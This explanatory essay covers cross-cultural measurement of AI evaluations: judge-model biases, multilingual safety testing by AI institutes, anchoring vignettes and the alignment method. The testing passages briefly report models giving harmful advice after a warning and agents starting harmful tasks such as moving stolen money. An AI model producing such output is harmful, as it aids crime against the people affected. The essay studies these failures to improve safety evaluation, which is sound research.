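The most questionable assumption is that the interaction is an error. Suppose the Swahili answers in the table are as good as the English ones, and only Judge 2 can assess Swahili accurately. Judge 2's score of 70 is then correct and Judge 1's 60 is too low, but double-centering changes both to 65.

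An analyst who put AI systems rather than judges in the rows could erase a real difference in quality. If system P were truly better in English and system Q in Swahili, the same arithmetic would give both systems 75 in English and 65 in Swahili. A Swahili speaker choosing between them could not tell from these scores that Q was better in Swahili. Mahmood and colleagues accept that the correction can remove real specialization, and recommend it only where the aim is one ranking for all languages.

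The correction raised the agreement between languages' rankings of the judges from .65 to .90, where 1 is perfect, on tasks not used to estimate it. This shows that the judges' habits carry over from task to task. The higher agreement isn't evidence that the corrected scores are right, because the method forces every language toward the same ranking. The estimates are also imprecise. The researchers calculate that an interaction must exceed about 10 points to stand out from noise, as GPT-4o's −20.6 in Spanish does.

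Mahmood and colleagues report that five judges' average verdict agreed with human preferences 68.7% of the time before the correction and 76.6% after it. But by their formula, the corrections in any one language add up to zero across the judges, so the average of all five shouldn't have changed. In the invented table, for example, the two judges average 75 in English both before and after. The improvement must therefore come from some other step in the procedure.

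### Government institutes check a judge in ten languages

Only human judgments can show whether a judge model is right, because studies with matched answers test only its consistency. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge model with human annotators. The participants were AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into breaking its rules). Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered in ten languages. The testing ran until early 2025, so these are old models.

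The judge disagreed with the annotators on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin Chinese, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. The rate was 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Kiswahili and Malay.

These rates don't rank the languages fairly, because the Cantonese and Farsi tests left out jailbreaking, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language that included it. The disagreements are also about different things. In French, the judge and the annotator agreed 97% of the time on whether an answer was acceptable, so most of the 8.3% disagreement was probably about whether the answer counted as a refusal.

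The most common mistake was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful advice anyway. The Japanese results show how a high rate of agreement can hide this. On one set of prompts, the judge and the annotators agreed on whether an answer was acceptable for 741 of 800 answers, or 93%. But the annotators found 111 answers unacceptable, and the judge accepted 59 of them. It never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. A developer who relied on this judge would have reported that 94% of the answers were acceptable, compared with 86% according to the annotators.

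Refusals also vary in form between languages. English refusals often began with "I cannot," while Farsi ones tended to explain first and decline later, or just offer a legal alternative. The opening words are therefore a good sign of refusal in English but a poor one in Farsi, and the judge usually missed a Farsi refusal unless it came at the start.

### The follow-up on agents

In a later exercise, the institutes tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that one judge model disagreed with human annotators about 23% of the time on average across nine languages, and another about 28%. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), gives a range of 15% to 36% for the first judge and 23% to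 41% for the second. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Some of the judges' errors were plain, such as classifying a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Others depended on how failure was defined. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, the annotators failed it for starting, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task. In most languages both judges were more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter, so applying the same correction for leniency to every language would have made the Chinese scores less accurate.

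The higher disagreement doesn't prove that agents are harder to judge, because the judge models, prompts, languages and procedure all changed between the two exercises. In the first, annotators could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them. In the second, the organizers kept the verdicts on a separate sheet.

### How good is the human standard?

Human labels aren't a fixed standard either. Only one person evaluated the Farsi answers in the first exercise, and some Korean reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but only the French annotator considered the details specific enough to be harmful. Even mixed-country groups disagree about hate speech in roughly a fifth of cases, so a judge that disagrees with one annotator 23% of the time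 may be little worse than a second annotator. The institutes would have needed two independent annotators per language to test this.

Sometimes the right label depends on the country. The Canadian team that evaluated the Cantonese answers noticed that a prompt meant to test copyright violation involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Helping with that request is harmless in Canada but might not be elsewhere. A judge needs information about which country's law to apply, and the language of the prompt doesn't provide it.

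### Can a model stand in for local raters?

The evidence on whether a model can replace raters from a particular culture varies widely by task. GPT-4o's scores closely tracked those of native speakers in *CARE*. The scores of the judges that Mehrabi and colleagues tested on translations in African languages correlated with human ratings at only .22 to .46. Those judges were weaker than GPT-4o, and the translations may have differed less in quality, but the comparison shows that good results in one setting don't necessarily carry over to another.

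*CultureConverse*, by Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), covers 58 groups, such as Taoist and Buddhist Chinese in Malaysia, across ten regions of East and Southeast Asia. A model plays a user from one of these groups who needs help with a task such as planning a wedding. The user reveals their circumstances over several messages but never states the cultural rules outright, so the assistant has to infer them. A judge model then scores the assistant's helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The benchmark has 14,610 conversations, and GPT-5 mini gave the best help of the 18 models tested.

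Tan and colleagues conclude from experiments with human annotators that the automated scores are a sufficient proxy for human judgment. But the judge receives a list of the relevant taboos and of what a good or bad answer would contain. In the wedding example, the list includes the danger of burning incense in a hotel and the offense of holding the ceremony in the seventh lunar month. The judge's agreement with people is therefore useful evidence that it can apply such a list, but doesn't show that it could have written one.

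Models also generate the lists, drawing on Wikipedia passages and a collection of 962 taboos. If these sources miss a custom, the simulated user won't raise it and the judge won't check for it. Real users from each group could reveal such gaps by bringing their own problems and rating the help they get.

Agreement with the majority can also hide how much people differ. Suppose 70% of a country's raters would accept each answer in a test, and a model accepts every answer. The model agrees with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time, while two random raters agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The model therefore agrees with raters more often than they agree with each other, even though its scores don't reflect the 30% who object.

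## Ways to make ratings comparable

Analysts can correct judge models' scores by double-centering them, and can screen a translated test for items with differential item functioning (DIF). Both methods use existing scores, and neither can distinguish a shift in every score from a real difference in quality. Survey researchers have tried to collect the information needed to tell the two apart by having everyone rate the same examples.

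### Anchoring vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say." Respondents also answered the question for five invented people who lacked clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, who has the most say and joins her neighbors in supporting an opposition candidate who seems certain to win, to Moses, who can't vote, thinks nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

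Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of hypothetical people whom all respondents rate on the same scale. Moses, a character in one vignette, has the same amount of say in government no matter who reads about him, so if Chinese respondents rate his say higher than Mexican respondents do, the two groups are using the scale differently.

The survey reached 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican provinces. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents. This was odd, because Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in a free election, and nothing like that had happened in China.

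The simplest correction replaces each person's answer with its position among that person's own ratings of the vignettes. Here it is with invented answers and only two vignettes:

| | Own say | Moses | Alison | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent in Mexico | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 (between Moses and Alison) |
| Respondent in China | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 (below Moses) |

The respondent in China gives the higher raw answer but has the lower position. Five vignettes give 11 possible positions. In the real survey, 40% of the Chinese respondents placed themselves below Moses.

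King and colleagues also give a version that treats the answers as ordinary numbers. Suppose each person answers along a line of their own, α + λξ, so that the intercept and loading can differ from one person to the next. If Moses's true level counts as 0 and Alison's as 1, a person's rating of Moses equals α and their rating of Alison equals α + λ. Their own level is then

ξ = (own rating − rating of Moses) / (rating of Alison − rating of Moses)

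This gives 0.33 for the respondent in Mexico and −1 for the one in China. Two vignettes are enough to remove both the intercept and the loading. This includes the effect of a habit that shifts every answer by the same amount, which factor analysis can miss.

For the real data, a model estimated where on a continuous scale each group switches from one answer to the next. Without the vignettes, Chinese respondents came out 0.67 standard deviations above Mexicans of the same age, sex and education. With the vignettes, they came out 0.36 below. The order reversed mainly because Chinese respondents had a lower bar for claiming some influence. Their border between "no say" and "little say" lay 1.06 units below the Mexican one. A person exactly on the Mexican border would answer "no say" half the time by Mexican standards, but only about 14% of the time by Chinese ones.

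Nobody has an independent measure of how much say people have in politics, but eyesight is easier to check. In surveys for the World Health Organization (WHO), people in China and Slovakia rated their difficulty in recognizing someone across a road, and half of them also took an eye test. The raw self-ratings showed no significant difference between the countries. The corrected ratings showed worse eyesight in China, as did the eye test.

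### When people read the vignettes differently

The correction depends on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone has the same understanding of the person in each vignette, apart from random error. Response consistency means that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the people in the vignettes.

Either can fail. If some Chinese respondents assumed that Moses could get help through personal connections, they would have rated him higher, and the correction would have lowered China's score too far. King and colleagues found a similar problem when they considered describing a healthy person as able to run 20 kilometers. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought that anyone who would consider this must be peculiar, if not mentally ill, and therefore less healthy than someone who could run five.

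Later tests of WHO's health vignettes were discouraging. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues (2015), in *Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research*, examined eight series of five vignettes, on topics such as pain and memory, in ten countries. Depending on the topic, only 44% to 70% of respondents put the vignettes in the expected order, even with ties counted in their favor. All eight series also failed a stricter test of whether people in different groups see the same distance between one vignette and the next. With samples of about 12,000 people, trivial differences can cause a series to fail, but the differences between countries were large, and larger than those by age, sex or education.

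The evidence on response consistency was more encouraging, but the correction still didn't make the eyesight ratings match the results of an eye test. Among six countries, both the raw and the corrected self-ratings ranked China first and Ghana fifth, while the test ranked Ghana first and China third. The successful comparison of China and Slovakia therefore doesn't guarantee that vignettes work for other countries, even on the same question.

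Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, found that both assumptions failed between countries in Africa and Asia, even though average ratings of the vignettes were nearly always in the right order. A correct order is therefore weak evidence of equivalence. Within single countries, vignette equivalence held in some places and failed in others. *Slipping Anchor?* reports violations of both assumptions within one country, among older people in England.

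Vignettes have worked somewhat better in schools. *Effects of anchoring vignettes on comparability and predictive validity of student self-reports* (He, Buchholz and Klieme, 2017) used answers from 296,415 students in 64 countries and regions who took part in PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Students rated how much their mathematics teacher supported them, and also rated three invented teachers. Albania, Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and Indonesia had the highest raw scores. After a correction based on two of the vignettes, the top five were Shanghai, Hong Kong, Macao, Singapore and Taiwan.

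He and colleagues credit the correction with removing a modesty bias in answers from Asian respondents. It also improved measurement invariance, though not always enough. When they treated the answers as continuous numbers, requiring equal intercepts lowered the comparative fit index by .106 for the raw scores and by .054 to .080 for the corrected ones. The limit was a drop of .01. The scores passed more often when they treated them as ordered categories.

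Part of this improvement could be artificial. The correction used the same vignette ratings for all four of a student's answers, so any quirk in those ratings affected all four and could make the questions look more alike. The vignettes also described how often teachers set and returned homework, but the questions about support hardly concerned homework. 63% of Albanian students put the invented teachers in an inconsistent order, compared with 11% of Russian students. Such mistakes were more common among poorer students and those with lower mathematics scores, so the correction is less reliable for them.

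### An inventory built from Chinese descriptions

Vignettes adjust for how people use a scale, but they can't add a quality that the questionnaire leaves out. *Indigenous Chinese Personality Constructs* (Cheung, Leung and colleagues, 2001) describes an attempt to avoid such omissions in the Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory. The developers started by collecting descriptions of people from Chinese novels, proverbs and psychological research, and by asking professionals and people in the street to describe themselves and others. The resulting inventory has 510 yes-or-no statements. Some of its scales measure traits found in Western questionnaires. Others measure harmony, concern for face (one's standing in the eyes of others), and *ren qing*, the exchange of favors and affection according to unwritten rules.

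To see whether these scales added anything, the researchers gave 279 students in Beijing and Guangzhou both the Chinese inventory and a translated American one, which measures the "Big Five" traits of neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. A joint factor analysis produced six factors, four of which combined scales from both inventories. The fifth, which the researchers named interpersonal relatedness, consisted only of Chinese scales, including *ren qing*, harmony and face. The sixth, openness, consisted only of American scales.

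Each inventory therefore lacked something that the other contained. *Relevance of openness as a personality dimension in Chinese culture* (2008) describes six openness scales that researchers later wrote to suit Chinese respondents. Among 1,911 adults, these scales merged with the Chinese inventory's existing factors rather than forming their own. When 1,094 students also took a short American inventory, four of the six grouped with its openness items. Openness was thus measurable in China, but whether it counted as a separate trait depended on which other questions were analyzed.

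Interpersonal relatedness also appeared outside China. Among 267 students of various ethnic backgrounds in Hawaii, a six-factor model fitted better than one that spread the Chinese scales over the Big Five. Both models fell below the usual minimum comparative fit index of .90. The five-factor model had an index of .80, and the reported figures imply about .85 for the six-factor model. Because Hawaii has many residents of Asian descent, this is a weak test of whether the factor exists far from China.

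*兼顾文化共通性与特殊性的人格研究* (2011), a Chinese-language article on the inventory, reports translations of a revised version into Dutch, English, Korean, Japanese, Romanian and Vietnamese. The inventory's factors matched well among students from several cultures. The researchers used Procrustes rotation, which turns one group's factors to match another's as closely as possible and so favors agreement. The match supports a similar factor structure across cultures, but it doesn't show that loadings or intercepts are equal.

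The extra factor doesn't always appear, even among Chinese respondents. Yik (2023), in *Mapping Chinese personality*, describes a 2008 analysis of data from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan that found only five factors. Several interpersonal relatedness items grouped with items about dependability and conscientiousness. Yik also cites a study that found measurement invariance between Americans and mainland Chinese for the imported conscientiousness scales. Local items can reveal a gap in an imported questionnaire, but such a gap doesn't make every imported scale unsuitable.

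### When only some items are stable

Suppose a helpfulness questionnaire has ten items, and only some of them work the same way in two countries. Under partial invariance, the other items still help measure differences between answers within each country, but the comparison of the countries' averages depends on the items that work the same way in both.

A comparison based on only two stable items, the usual minimum, can be very narrow. If the items are "The facts were correct" and "The answer was easy to read," the analyst is comparing only accuracy and readability. If raters in one country also care about tact, the comparison may leave out the part of helpfulness that matters most to them. An error in either item would also have a large effect, and there would be no majority of items to show which one is wrong.

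Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced alignment, the method behind Bratt's adjusted trust scores, in 2014 for comparisons of many groups, where finding stable items by hand is laborious. When each group has its own loadings and intercepts, many combinations of these and the group averages fit the data equally well. Alignment chooses the combination with the lowest total cost, where a difference of size x in a loading or intercept between two groups costs

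f(x) = (x² + ε)^(1/4)

Here ε is a tiny constant, so the loss is roughly the square root of the difference. One difference of 1 gives a loss of 1, while four differences of 0.25 give a total loss of 2. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a few large differences over many small ones.

In this invented example, all loadings are 1. Country B scores 0.5 lower than country A on four items and the same on a fifth.

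| Assumed gap in helpfulness | Remaining differences in intercepts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | Four of 0.5 | 2.83 |
| B is 0.4 lower | Four of 0.1, one of 0.4 | 1.90 |
| B is 0.5 lower | One of 0.5 | 0.71 |

The alignment method would select the last row, so an analyst using it would conclude that answers are less helpful in B and that the fifth item is unusual. A plain average of the five items would give a gap of 0.4.

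If a harsh translation had lowered ratings on the four items and only the fifth was sound, alignment would still choose the same row, and it would be wrong. Like the search for anchor items, alignment depends on most items working in nearly the same way across groups. The conventional limit of 25% non-invariant loadings and intercepts is a rule of thumb, because a small share of large shifts in one direction can distort comparisons more than a larger share of shifts that cancel out.

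### A study of AI helpfulness

Few researchers have applied these methods to people's ratings of AI. Schmidmaier and colleagues used multi-group factor analysis for their scale of perceived empathy, but nobody seems to have tried anchoring vignettes on ratings of helpfulness. A study combining the methods could start with the United States, Mexico, Japan and Kenya.

**Interviews.** Local researchers would show people real requests, each with several answers, and ask which answer they would want and why. Serpell similarly asked Chewa adults which child they would send on an errand. The researchers in each country would sort the reasons into themes before seeing anyone else's list, so that the first country's categories weren't applied to all the others.

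Some items would be common to all the lists, such as "I could act on this answer." Others would come from one country, perhaps "The answer showed respect for my family." Raters everywhere would receive both kinds, because one country's items may also matter elsewhere. Researchers learned that interpersonal relatedness might matter in Hawaii only because they tried the Chinese inventory's scales there.

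**Fixed answers.** Every rater would also score the same few example answers, mixed in with the new ones. These would do the work of Moses and Alison. In the opening example of this subject, a chatbot's answer averaged 4.1 in Argentina and 3.6 in Japan. Suppose a weak fixed answer averages 2.1 in Argentina and 2.0 in Japan, and a strong one 4.6 and 4.0. The chatbot's position between them is then

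Argentina: (4.1 − 2.1) / (4.6 − 2.1) = 0.80

Japan: (3.6 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 0.80

If the fixed answers are equally good in both countries, the half-point gap came entirely from how people used the scale.

Response consistency is more plausible in ratings of AI than in health surveys, where people rate themselves and then a stranger. Researchers often give the stranger the respondent's sex or age to encourage respondents to apply the same standards to both, but *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies* (Grol-Prokopczyk, 2014) found that this sometimes seems not to work. Raters of AI would judge the same kind of thing each time and needn't know which answers are fixed. They would also see the answer itself, whereas a health vignette has to describe someone's condition in a few sentences. Partly for this reason, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried pictures in *Improving Anchoring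 Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*.

Vignette equivalence is the harder assumption, because an answer can be more useful in one country than in another. The safest examples have faults that anyone would recognize, such as a wrong conversion from miles to kilometers or a set of instructions without the last step. A middle example would provide a check: if raters in Mexico place it halfway between the weak and strong answers but raters in Japan place it four-fifths of the way up, the two groups don't see the three answers alike. Tact would need its own examples, since people who are strict about errors may be generous about manners.

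**Bilingual raters.** When Americans use an English form and Japanese people use a Japanese one, a difference in their ratings could come from the wording or from the people. Yik, Kwok and De Roover (2026), in *Measuring Chinese Personality in 8 Minutes*, checked a short Chinese personality questionnaire with bilingual and monolingual samples and found acceptable validity across languages. To apply this to AI, bilingual raters would read the same AI answers and receive the form in a randomly chosen language. Suppose Americans average 4.0 and Japanese raters 3.4, while bilinguals in Japan average 3.7 with the English form and 3.5 with the Japanese one. The wording would then explain about 0.2 of the 0.6-point gap. This estimate is for bilinguals, who may have more contact with American habits than their neighbors and may adopt different standards in each language. To measure the effect of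 the answers' language, researchers could randomly assign raters to original or translated answers and give them all the same form.

The analysis has to separate differences between answers from differences between raters, because a generous rater gives high marks on every item, which makes the items correlate even if they measure unrelated qualities. A two-level factor analysis does this by giving answers and raters their own factors. The researchers would then test whether the answer-level structure, loadings and intercepts are the same in each country. If the structure differs, they should not compare total scores. If only the intercepts differ, they may be able to use the fixed answers to correct the averages.

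As a rough guide to sample size, if 200 raters per country each scored 15 of 300 new answers, every answer would get ten sets of ratings from each country. That may be too few, because if two raters agreed as little as those in D3CODE, at about .10, an average of ten ratings would have a reliability of only .53. Reaching .80 would take about 40 ratings per answer.

Existing data could supply parts of the study:

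| Part | Possible source | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Views of a good answer | Anthropic's interviews in 70 languages | People who don't use Claude |
| Ratings of separate qualities | PRISM | Ratings of rejected answers, and languages other than English |
| Many raters per prompt | Community Alignment | Ratings of separate qualities |
| Locally written questions | CARE | More than a few annotators per language |
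| Graded example answers | Havaldar and colleagues' five reply styles | Replies from an AI to a user |
| The same answers in many languages | Zhou and colleagues' translations | Human ratings in each language |

Community Alignment would be the best starting point, because its negatively correlated sampling gives raters answers that really differ. Researchers could reuse some of its prompts and add a questionnaire in each local language. None of these datasets has a fixed set of answers that people in every country rated on several qualities, so the main part of the study would need new data.

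### Separate scores for each country

Sometimes ratings from different countries can't be made comparable. The interviews may produce lists with little in common, or raters in two countries may rank the fixed answers in opposite orders. Developers can then give each country its own questionnaire and report its scores separately.

Such a score can be useful without being comparable. Cheung and colleagues describe research in which the harmony and *ren qing* items helped predict filial piety among Chinese respondents, even after controlling for the Big Five. A Kenyan helpfulness score could likewise predict which assistant Kenyans keep using and show whether a new version is better for them. It would also give developers a reason to improve qualities that a shared questionnaire leaves out.

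The cost is that models no longer have a place on a single scale. In this invented example, three models have local scores out of 100:

| | Japan | Kenya | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model Q | 75 | 55 | 65 |
| Model R | 70 | 68 | 69 |

P beats Q in both countries, so it is the better choice however the two scales compare. P beats R in Japan but loses to it in Kenya. The average favors P by a point, but if the Kenyan scale ran to 200 and every Kenyan score were doubled, R would win by 103 to 100. Neither result is more correct, because nothing establishes the size of a Kenyan point relative to a Japanese one. A company that must release one model everywhere has to decide openly how much weight to give each country.

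Local scores also make unequal service harder to detect. P's 80 in Japan and 60 in Kenya may reflect a worse product for Kenyans or a stricter questionnaire, and a company could use that uncertainty to excuse doing nothing. Facts from outside the questionnaire can help. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, gives the example of using public records to check whether people voted as they said they did. For an AI assistant, researchers could record whether users completed a tax form or fixed a program. A large gap in success on equally difficult tasks would be good evidence of unequal service, even if the two countries' helpfulness scores could not be compared.
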